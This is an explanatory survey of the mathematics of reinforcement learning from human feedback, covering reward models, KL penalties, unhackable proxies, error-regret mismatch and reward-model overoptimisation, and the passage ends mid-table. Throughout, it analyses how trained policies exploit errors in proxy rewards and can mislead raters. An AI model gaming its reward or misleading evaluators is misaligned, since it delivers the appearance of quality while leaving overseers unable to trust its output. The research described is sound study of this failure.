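# Theoretical failure modes of reinforcement learning from human feedback and their relevance to deployed assistants

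## What does training on human feedback do, and what does it assume?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. Along with other methods, developers use RLHF to turn a language model, which by itself only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks.

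RLHF is appealing because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one or to define "good" in advance. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. They credit work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017 with popularising the modern form. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) then described how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since proved results about how RLHF can go wrong, many of them by removing an assumption from an idealised version that provably works.

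### From comparisons to a reward model

Training begins with a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The base policy is the model before reward optimisation, usually a language model already trained on examples of good answers. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a paid rater which is better.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that recent sources are worth checking. The person preferred the second answer. The data record that choice but not the reason for it, which could have been the name, the extra detail or the cautious tone.

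Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden reward r, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is a logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so raters pick A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 raises that to about 95. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73, so comparisons can be used to estimate differences in reward but not its absolute level.

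Developers typically build the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice, so it is 0.31 when the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores it one point lower. The fitted model supplies a proxy reward, the measurable score that training will optimise in place of the true reward, which is how good an answer is by the standard the designers care about.

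### Optimising against the reward model

In the last stage the policy trains to maximise

expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the base policy

KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base policy's. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. Training subtracts β, the KL penalty weight, from the reward for each nat of divergence, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In practice, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation samples answers, scores them, subtracts the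 penalty and shifts probability towards answers with higher penalised scores.

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt,

new probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the base policy gives the higher-scoring one 10% of the time. If the reward model puts that answer one point ahead, the optimal policy gives it 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1.

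An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero, but language models give a small probability to almost any string of text, and the exponential grows quickly. An answer that the base policy would give once in a million tries becomes as likely as a near-certain one if its proxy reward is about 14β higher. The formula raises the probability of a rare answer in the same way whether the answer is excellent or the reward model has scored it too high.

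Best-of-N does not train the policy further. The developer draws N answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The usual formula for the resulting KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.8 nats for N = 16. This is an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) constructs cases where it is well above the actual divergence. In one, a prompt has five possible answers. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. At N = 100 the formula gives 3.6 nats, but the selection is still almost entirely among the four common answers, so the actual divergence is about 1.4 nats if the rewards all differ.

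Researchers often treat best-of-N as a stand-in for the KL-penalised optimum, which is partly justified. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in an idealised model of text, the two converge when N grows exponentially with the length of the answer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that no such guarantee holds in general for a fixed N, and analyses a randomised variant whose distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A theorem about best-of-N therefore may not hold for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

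Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the exact solution to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of its new-to-old probability ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. This method has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model.

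### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions that an agent passes through, and its return is the total reward along the way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if raters see everything and choose between trajectories by the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible trajectory, up to one constant that all of them share.

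*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) restates the result and briefly explains why it holds. The logistic function is one-to-one, so each choice rate corresponds to exactly one gap in return (73% corresponds to a gap of about 1). The gaps between every trajectory and one reference trajectory therefore determine all the returns up to an unknown constant, the return of the reference. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change how policies rank, so the comparisons also determine the best policy.

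The guarantee depends on raters making mistakes. If raters never erred, their choices would reveal only how the outcomes rank, such as good, middling and bad. The ranking does not show whether getting the middling outcome for sure is better than a coin toss between the other two. That depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, which can be inferred from how often raters confuse them. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies heavily on this exact pattern of error.

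The assumptions behind the guarantee are these:

- Raters see everything that bears on the reward. An assistant that browses or runs commands out of their sight already breaks this.
- All the comparisons express one set of preferences, although real raters disagree.
- Those preferences hold still, both during training and afterwards.
- Raters err in a known pattern, often when two trajectories are close in value and hardly ever when they are far apart. A flaw that fools nearly every rater does not fit the pattern.
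- Data are unlimited, so that raters compare every pair many times over.

The last assumption is far from what happens in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 fragments each. Raters see a tiny fraction of them, and the reward model estimates the reward for the rest. Even with unlimited data, the theorem does not constrain the reward in situations that cannot arise in the training environment, so if deployment makes those situations possible, the comparisons do not determine the reward there. The theorem shows that the comparisons contain enough information to identify the best policy, but not that training will find it.

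Skalse and colleagues think it unlikely that such assumptions ever hold perfectly. Lang and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model of raters false in practice. They also consider it optimistic, so they expect real problems to be at least as bad as the ones they derive from it. This is reasonable, but they do not prove it.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues divided the known problems into three stages: human feedback, the reward model and the policy. Most of the assumptions above concern the first stage. Within each stage, they separated "tractable" problems, which better practice could address, from "fundamental" ones, which would take a method other than RLHF. They classed raters' carelessness as tractable, but classed raters' inability to judge hard tasks, and the ease with which outputs can mislead them, as fundamental. They call the distinction soft, and some placements look debatable now.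 For example, they classed raters' partial view of events as tractable, but a year later Lang and colleagues found settings in which no amount of feedback resolves the resulting ambiguity.

### How developers train assistants in 2026

The 2023 taxonomy describes a pipeline centred on human evaluators, who still have a role in it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports hiring workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market about Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists such data in its description of that older model's post-training.

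Users also contribute training data. Anthropic may train on conversations that people rate with the thumbs buttons or otherwise agree to share, and on its own employees' use of internal versions. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to users' settings. Neither company's summary makes clear whether a user's approval serves as a reward or the conversation is simply more text to learn from. This distinction is central to whether the pursuit of approval makes assistants flatter people.

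An AI model can also replace the human rater and judge answers against written principles. Rafailov and colleagues already described language models labelling answers from a text rubric, and Liu and colleagues treat AI feedback as an established extension of RLHF. It is hard to tell how much the leading developers rely on it. Anthropic says its post-training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, a public statement of how the assistant should behave, but its short account of the training process does not explain how the constitution affects the reward. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra attributes part of the model's better alignment to changes in "grading during reinforcement learning", but does not specify who or what does the grading.

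Verifiable rewards require no judgement. A program computes the reward by running a unit test or comparing the final answer with a known one. Anthropic reports reinforcement learning in coding and computer-use environments, where such checks suit the tasks, and in separate environments for alignment. This training is done at a large scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions that the company inspected summaries of more than a million training transcripts. A passed test is still a proxy reward, since code can pass its tests and be wrong.

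Anthropic's and OpenAI's summaries of training content do not give the proportions of this mix, the strength of any KL penalty (β) or the accuracy of any reward model. OpenAI's summary lists data from vendors and experienced professionals, along with synthetic data from the company's own models, but does not mention preference comparisons or reward models. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what a theorem that depends on β predicts for a named product, and they cannot easily trace a fault in a deployed assistant to one source of reward. Better evidence about causes comes from experiments in which researchers control the training and from developers' explanations of their own mistakes.

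### How to read a failure theorem

Many failure theorems show that there is some reward function and some environment in which training goes wrong. A single constructed case is enough to prove such a theorem, which rules out any blanket promise of safety but doesn't show how common the bad cases are. For example, Skalse and colleagues prove that even error-free comparisons leave a certain minimum of ambiguity about the reward in every environment. They also prove an upper limit on this ambiguity, which some environments reach. Treating that limit as typical would be a misreading of the theorem.

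In other theorems, the failure occurs in every case that meets the conditions, so their relevance depends on whether real training meets those conditions. A worst-case bound on regret, the gap in true reward between the best available policy and the one obtained, can permit enormous regret even when typical regret is close to zero. Results about limits, such as unlimited data or a β approaching zero, describe where a process is heading, but a training run may stop long before it gets there.

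A theorem can be true even if no real system meets its assumptions, and a product can fail in the way a theorem describes for a different reason. If one of the assumptions behind the positive result is false, the guarantee no longer holds, but that doesn't show that harm will follow. OpenAI's raters in 2022 surely disagreed at times, and their choices surely didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, yet they still judged InstructGPT's answers more appropriate than those of the model it was trained from. This is evidence that the method works, though InstructGPT had been trained to win the approval of people like them.

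## Can an imperfect reward be safe to optimise?

InstructGPT improved even though its reward model must have been wrong about some answers. A developer would like to know in advance which errors in a proxy reward are harmless. With the safest kind of proxy, any policy that earned more proxy reward than another would earn at least as much true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable and prove that no non-trivial examples exist if policies can act randomly.

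### A proxy that ranks every outcome correctly

Suppose a task can end in three ways, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2. The proxy ranks the outcomes correctly but scores B half a point too high.

One policy produces C with probability 0.6 and A otherwise, so it earns 1.2 on average by either measure. Another always produces B, which earns a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true reward of 1. Switching from the first policy to the second would raise the proxy reward by 0.3 but lower the true reward by 0.2.

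The proxy must therefore rank the outcomes correctly and also place B exactly halfway between A and C. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, an unhackable proxy is either equivalent to the true reward, meaning it ranks policies in the same order, or trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score.

The proof depends on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Later occurrences may count for less. So if a policy follows one plan with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, its expected reward is 0.6 times the first plan's plus 0.4 times the second's.

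In the example, both rewards make "always C" the best policy and "always A" the worst. "Always B" is worth as much as a mixture of the two with 50% C under the true reward, but 75% C under the proxy. Any mixture between these, such as one with 60% C, is therefore better than "always B" under the true reward and worse under the proxy. The two rewards avoid such disagreements only if they place every policy at the same point between worst and best, in which case they rank all policies identically.

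This version of the argument needs a policy that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. A policy that considers only its current situation can't do that. In a hallway, for example, it would have to choose left or right afresh at every step instead of picking a direction once. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by showing that small changes to a policy's action probabilities can shift its visit frequencies in every direction the environment allows. The linear argument then works inside any small region of policies, so the theorem applies to every set that contains such a region. These sets include the policies whose reward is within any fixed margin of the best and the policies that are almost deterministic.

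The theorem is about pairs of policies, whether or not training would move from one to the other. In the example, fully optimising the proxy leads to "always C", which is the best policy. The KL-penalised optimum is also safe, because it multiplies C's probability by more than B's, and B's by more than A's, so true reward never falls, however small β is.

The definition also ignores the size of the loss. In this example, no change that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward by more than 0.5, the size of the error in B's score. The definition is also symmetric, so a pair counts as hackable if some policy has a low proxy reward and a very high true reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is rarely a worry, because a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. They call their definition "arguably too strict".

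### When the choice of policies is limited

If the only options are "always A", "always B" and "always C", the proxy in the example has no fault, because it ranks all three correctly. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set of policies always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so at the first tie the reward has stopped distinguishing some policies but has not reversed the order of any. In the example, one such proxy gives A, B and C scores of 0, 2 and 2, which makes B and C tie but never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

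*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory to agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, found that this proof needs another condition. The policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. For example, three policies that produce C with probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and A otherwise, break the condition. A reward's ranking of them depends only on whether it scores C above, below or equal to A, so a second reward must rank them in the same order, in reverse order or all equally. The paper calls the correction minor because most sets of policies easily meet the condition.

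Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each adding 1 to the true reward. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must settle on a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that also leaves out the bedroom is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward. Even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on a random one day in ten, averages 0.1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

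The finite result weakens the conclusion for real assistants, which cannot follow every conceivable policy. An assistant that always returns its most likely answer, up to some maximum length, has a finite number of possible policies. One that samples its answers is still limited by its network, because even a trillion adjustable weights can reach only a thin slice of a space with more than 10⁹⁰⁰ dimensions, roughly one for each possible answer. That slice contains no region where the probabilities can vary in every direction, so the impossibility theorem doesn't cover it. Unhackable proxies may or may not exist there. Skalse and colleagues give one infinite set of policies where a simplified reward works and another where it fails.

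This result doesn't give developers a usable proxy, however. The construction for finite sets starts from the true reward, which they don't have, and the proxy it produces may differ from the true reward only by a single tie between policies. The theorem gives no reason to expect that a reward model fitted to human comparisons will be one of the safe proxies.

### Low average error and high regret

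Developers can measure how accurate a learned reward model is on data like its training data, but Lukas Fluri and colleagues (ICML 2025) show that a low average error does not guarantee low regret. They use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where the error is low but the regret is high.

A prompt might have one bad answer, worth 0, that makes up a millionth of the training data, while all the other answers are worth 1. If the reward model scores the others correctly but gives the bad answer a 5, its average error is only five millionths of the reward range. A policy trained without a penalty would still give the bad answer every time.

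A KL penalty helps here. If the base policy also gives the bad answer once in a million tries, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives it 0.3% of the time. Raising the mistaken score from 5 to 10 only doubles the average error, but the optimal policy then gives the bad answer 98.5% of the time. This happens because the average error weights each answer by its frequency in the data, while optimisation raises an answer's probability exponentially with its score.

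Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will contain hardly any answers in that style, so the reward model can score harmful ones highly with little effect on its average error.

Low error does suffice if the data give some probability to every action in every situation and the error is small enough. For a single prompt, the sufficient condition of Fluri and colleagues becomes

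average error < probability of the rarest answer × permitted regret / √2

with the error and the regret both measured as fractions of the reward range. If the rarest answer makes up a millionth of the data and the developer will accept a regret of 0.1, the average error must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. No general guarantee can loosen this limit by more than a factor of √2. With 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers, the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹⁴⁰, and no reward model will ever be that accurate.

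Choosing the data more carefully may not help either. Suppose a developer accepts an average error of 1%, and there are 101 separate ways of answering badly. Whatever data the developer collects, at least one of these ways must make up less than 1% of it. A reward model could score those answers as highly as the best answer and still stay within the limit.

Regularisation, which penalises distance from the base policy, gives a partial guarantee. If the data cover everything and the base policy isn't already the best choice under the penalised true reward, a low enough error ensures that training improves on the base policy. But for any fixed penalty, the mismatch can still occur if bad answers are rare enough in the data. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this negative result for RLHF itself, with Bradley–Terry raters, a KL penalty and comparisons sampled from the base policy. It requires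 every prompt to have at least one bad answer that the base policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. This is realistic because language models concentrate nearly all their probability on a tiny share of the possible answers.

All these results concern the worst reward model consistent with a given error, and training may be unlikely to produce that model. A real reward model generalises, and one that has learned to penalise a harmful answer in English and French will probably do so in Italian as well. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and describe their results as "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. That seems fair, since the theorem shows that a reward model's test error alone can't establish that the policy trained on it is safe.

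### Judging a proxy from the base policy

Unhackability also doesn't distinguish a sensible proxy with small flaws from one that nobody would choose. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a definition of reward hacking that does. It requires the proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

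By this definition, the A, B, C proxy is not hackable, since fully optimising it leads to "always C". The negative of the true reward is not a proxy, because its correlation is −1.

The definition suits assistants better because RLHF already starts from a base policy. Raters usually compare that policy's answers, so a reward model that has learned well should correlate with the true reward on such answers, even if it is badly wrong about answers the base policy almost never gives. The base policy is also a natural standard, since a developer could release it instead. But the standard is lenient, because a policy that improves greatly during training and then loses nearly all the gain has not hacked its reward under this definition.

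The definition leads to a guarantee. For any policy that takes only actions the base policy sometimes takes,

true gain / σ(true) ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ(proxy) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured from the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under that policy. The χ² divergence, another measure of distance from the base policy, is the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the new policy's outputs, minus one. The formula works because, under the base policy, a share 1 − r² of the variance in the proxy is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can raise its proxy score by favouring outputs that score well on that share, and the χ² divergence limits how far it can do so.

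Suppose the base policy produces A, B and C equally often. The correlation is then about 0.96, and χ² is 2 for any policy that always produces the same outcome. For "always C", the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, and the actual gain is 1. For "always B", it guarantees only that true reward will not fall, and true reward stays the same even though the proxy reward rises by a third of a point.

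The guarantee is weak for policies that move far from the base policy. If a policy always gives an answer that the base policy gives one time in a million, its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 14 nats, but its χ² divergence is about a million. At a correlation of 0.9, the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 436 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but the guaranteed gain is never above zero. A developer who maximises the guaranteed gain can still avoid hacking, because keeping the base policy makes that gain exactly zero.

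Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on a language model, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, whereas a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between training runs. For each penalty, they also picked the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not do.

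The choice of penalty matters more for agents. When an assistant gives a single answer, limiting changes in its actions also limits changes in the situations it reaches. Over many steps, small changes in actions can add up to large changes in situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy eventually moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can provide a guarantee like theirs in general, which gives reason to doubt that a penalty adequate for chat will be adequate for long tasks.

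Their guarantee also requires a value for r. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. This tightens the guarantee slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.54 for "always C" in the example. But they acknowledge there is no principled way to choose r. If a developer overestimates the correlation, the guarantee may be false.

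### Repairing the reward during training

Another approach is to correct the proxy where optimisation exposes its errors. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a human-written reward. They train a policy on it, collect preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, learn a correction to add to the reward, then repeat the process. The method favours lowering scores that were wrongly high, and leaves the reward unchanged where it already agrees with the preferences.

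They prove that if the optimal policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then the data include comparisons between the two policies. The repaired reward is consistent with those comparisons and still ranks the trained policy first, so the preferences can't have favoured the reference policy. This rules out hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, with the reference policy as the base. It also makes the repaired reward unhackable in the strict sense, but only over those two policies.

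The proof assumes that preferences are error-free and based on how far each action falls short of the best one, and that the comparisons cover everything either policy might do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the assumption about preferences strong. They tested the method with simulated preferences in a small grid world and in simulators of traffic, pandemic policy and diabetes treatment, but not on a language model. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, although in the diabetes simulator further optimisation of the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. For assistants, the most useful part of the idea is probably to collect new comparisons on the trained policy's own answers, which the original data may have missed.

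### How often optimisation goes wrong

Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and experiments support this. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues generated thousands of small environments, such as grids and branching trees, with random true rewards. They paired each true reward with proxies that ranged from similar to very different, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Nearly all the pairs tested would have been hackable in the strict sense, so most hackable proxies did not produce this pattern.

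The geometric explanation uses the same linearity as the impossibility theorem. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. A reward is a direction in this space, and the best policy is at the corner furthest in that direction. A proxy that points in a slightly different direction from the true reward often leads to the same corner. If the angle between them exceeds some critical value, the optimum jumps to another corner, and true reward can drop suddenly.

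The 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often RLHF fails. Karwowski and colleagues chose their proxies at random, whereas a reward model learns from human judgements, and their environments had at most a few hundred states. In an earlier study that Skalse and colleagues cite, researchers built flawed proxies by hand and saw hacking in five of nine settings. The rate depends on how the proxy was made and how strongly training optimises it. Researchers have directly measured how quickly language models reach the point where hacking begins.

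A reward model's accuracy does not show that it is safe to optimise without limit, and even a perfect ranking of outcomes would not show this. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to find a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

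## How hard can a model be optimised against a learned reward?

Finding the point where optimisation starts to do harm would require people to rate answers at every stage of training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reduced the cost by using a large "gold" reward model instead of human raters and treating its scores as the true reward. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models while recording the scores from both the smaller and gold models.

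The gold model, which came from the InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. During optimisation, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation.

### The curve and its peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score closely followed two formulas:

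best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Roughly, *a* reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and *b* reflects how fast the reward model's errors offset that rise. Both can vary with the reward model's size and training data.

The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak because KL divergence is d squared. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or an N of about 1,400.

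The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is a − b − b log d, so the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d. The gain falls back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

These formulas are unproven fits to data. Gao and colleagues tried several forms and kept the ones that fitted best. They chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

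Larger proxy reward models moved the peak further out. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. Some changes to a policy, such as favouring one synonym over another, can add KL divergence without affecting either score. Knowing a safe KL budget for one method therefore doesn't help a developer much in setting one for another method.

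Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall in quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used this method and two similar ones to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In place of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset. With weak penalties, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but the best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

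Some newer reward models are language models that write out a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used such judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, to train policies to write stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold model. In one run, the policy's gold Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the standard Elo scale, the final policy would lose about 85% of comparisons with the policy at its peak. Other runs were still close to their best when training stopped.

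A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to its value in training. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered at once, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once trained the policy with the higher peak score. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. In a separate experiment, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. These findings illustrate the earlier result that a low average error does not guarantee low regret.

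The evidence is less clear on whether larger policies overoptimise sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less, because it started out better, but that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With a reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues saw an 8-billion-parameter policy peak around training step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. Training steps and KL divergence are different measures, so both results can be right.

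### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible answers, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. Someone collects M comparisons without knowing which prompt will come next. If the policy may move at most K nats from the base policy, then

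gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The fraction p measures the overlap between prompts, meaning how often a comparison that someone made for one prompt is useful for another.

The proof bounds the gain twice. The first bound comes from the KL budget. The base policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its answer follows the normal distribution. For any positive number t, a standard inequality then requires

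K ≥ t × gain − t²σ²/2

Setting t to gain/σ² turns this into K ≥ gain²/(2σ²), so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

The second bound comes from the number of comparisons, M. These involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the top answer out of about 2pM, and the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The exact argument includes one more option, an answer with no gain, which accounts for the 1 in the formula.

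With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and an ample KL budget, 300,000 comparisons cap the gain at about 4.2, and ten times as many raise the cap only to about 4.7. With 300,000 comparisons, moving more than 8.7 nats from the base policy can't raise the cap, so the formula suggests optimising no further than that. Ten times the data extends that distance by only 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues also construct an example, consisting of comparisons, a base policy and a proxy, that comes within a constant factor of the ceiling on the gain, even when raters' errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. Here, an answer's proxy reward is its average true reward given the comparisons. A policy's expected proxy reward therefore equals its expected true reward, so true reward levels off under harder optimisation and never falls. A ceiling on the gain thus does not by itself imply a decline. True reward falls only if the reward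 model overrates some of the answers that optimisation favours.

To test the formula, they sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off. A gold model with 70 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. A linear fit in √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in this peak (R²). With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained 95 to 96%.

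The experiment is good evidence that gains grow very slowly with the amount of data. √(log M) fitted the results much better than M or √M did, but only slightly better than log M, so the results are weak evidence for the exact form. The experiment also used gold scores to find the best N, which a developer could not do, and it selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy. The paper leaves tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

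The figure of 4.2 is only an illustration. In the theoretical model, learning that one answer is good gives no information about similar answers, whereas real reward models generalise. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylised measure, and developers have no obvious way to measure it for an assistant.

### Why true reward turns down

The square root of KL divergence gives an upper limit on the gain. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

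gain in the optimised reward = β × (KL of new from base + KL of base from new)

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. It has two parts because KL divergence depends on direction. The first part averages over the new policy's answers and the second over the base policy's.

As in direct preference optimisation, the proof expresses an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, plus a constant. That logarithm averages to the first KL divergence over the new policy's answers, and to the negative of the second over the base policy's answers. Subtracting the base policy's average reward from the new policy's cancels the constant and leaves the formula.

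In the earlier example with two answers, optimisation at β = 1 raised the higher-scoring answer's share from 10% to about 23%. The scores differ by one point, so the average score rose by 0.132. The KL divergences between the original and optimised models, taken in both directions, are 0.073 and 0.059, which also add up to 0.132.

This formula gives the gain in whichever reward the policy optimises, which in practice is the proxy. For the true reward, Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive another identity:

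gain in true reward = covariance of true reward with the new-to-old probability ratio

The covariance is over the base policy's answers. True reward rises if the answers that training makes more likely are, on balance, better. As β falls, the ratio grows fastest for the answers with the highest proxy reward, until only those answers determine whether true reward rises.

Suppose 89.9% of the base policy's answers are ordinary, worth 0 on both measures. Another 10% are good, worth 1 on both. The remaining 0.1% are flawed, with a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores them at 2. The optimal policy then behaves as follows:

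| Penalty weight β | Share of flawed answers | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
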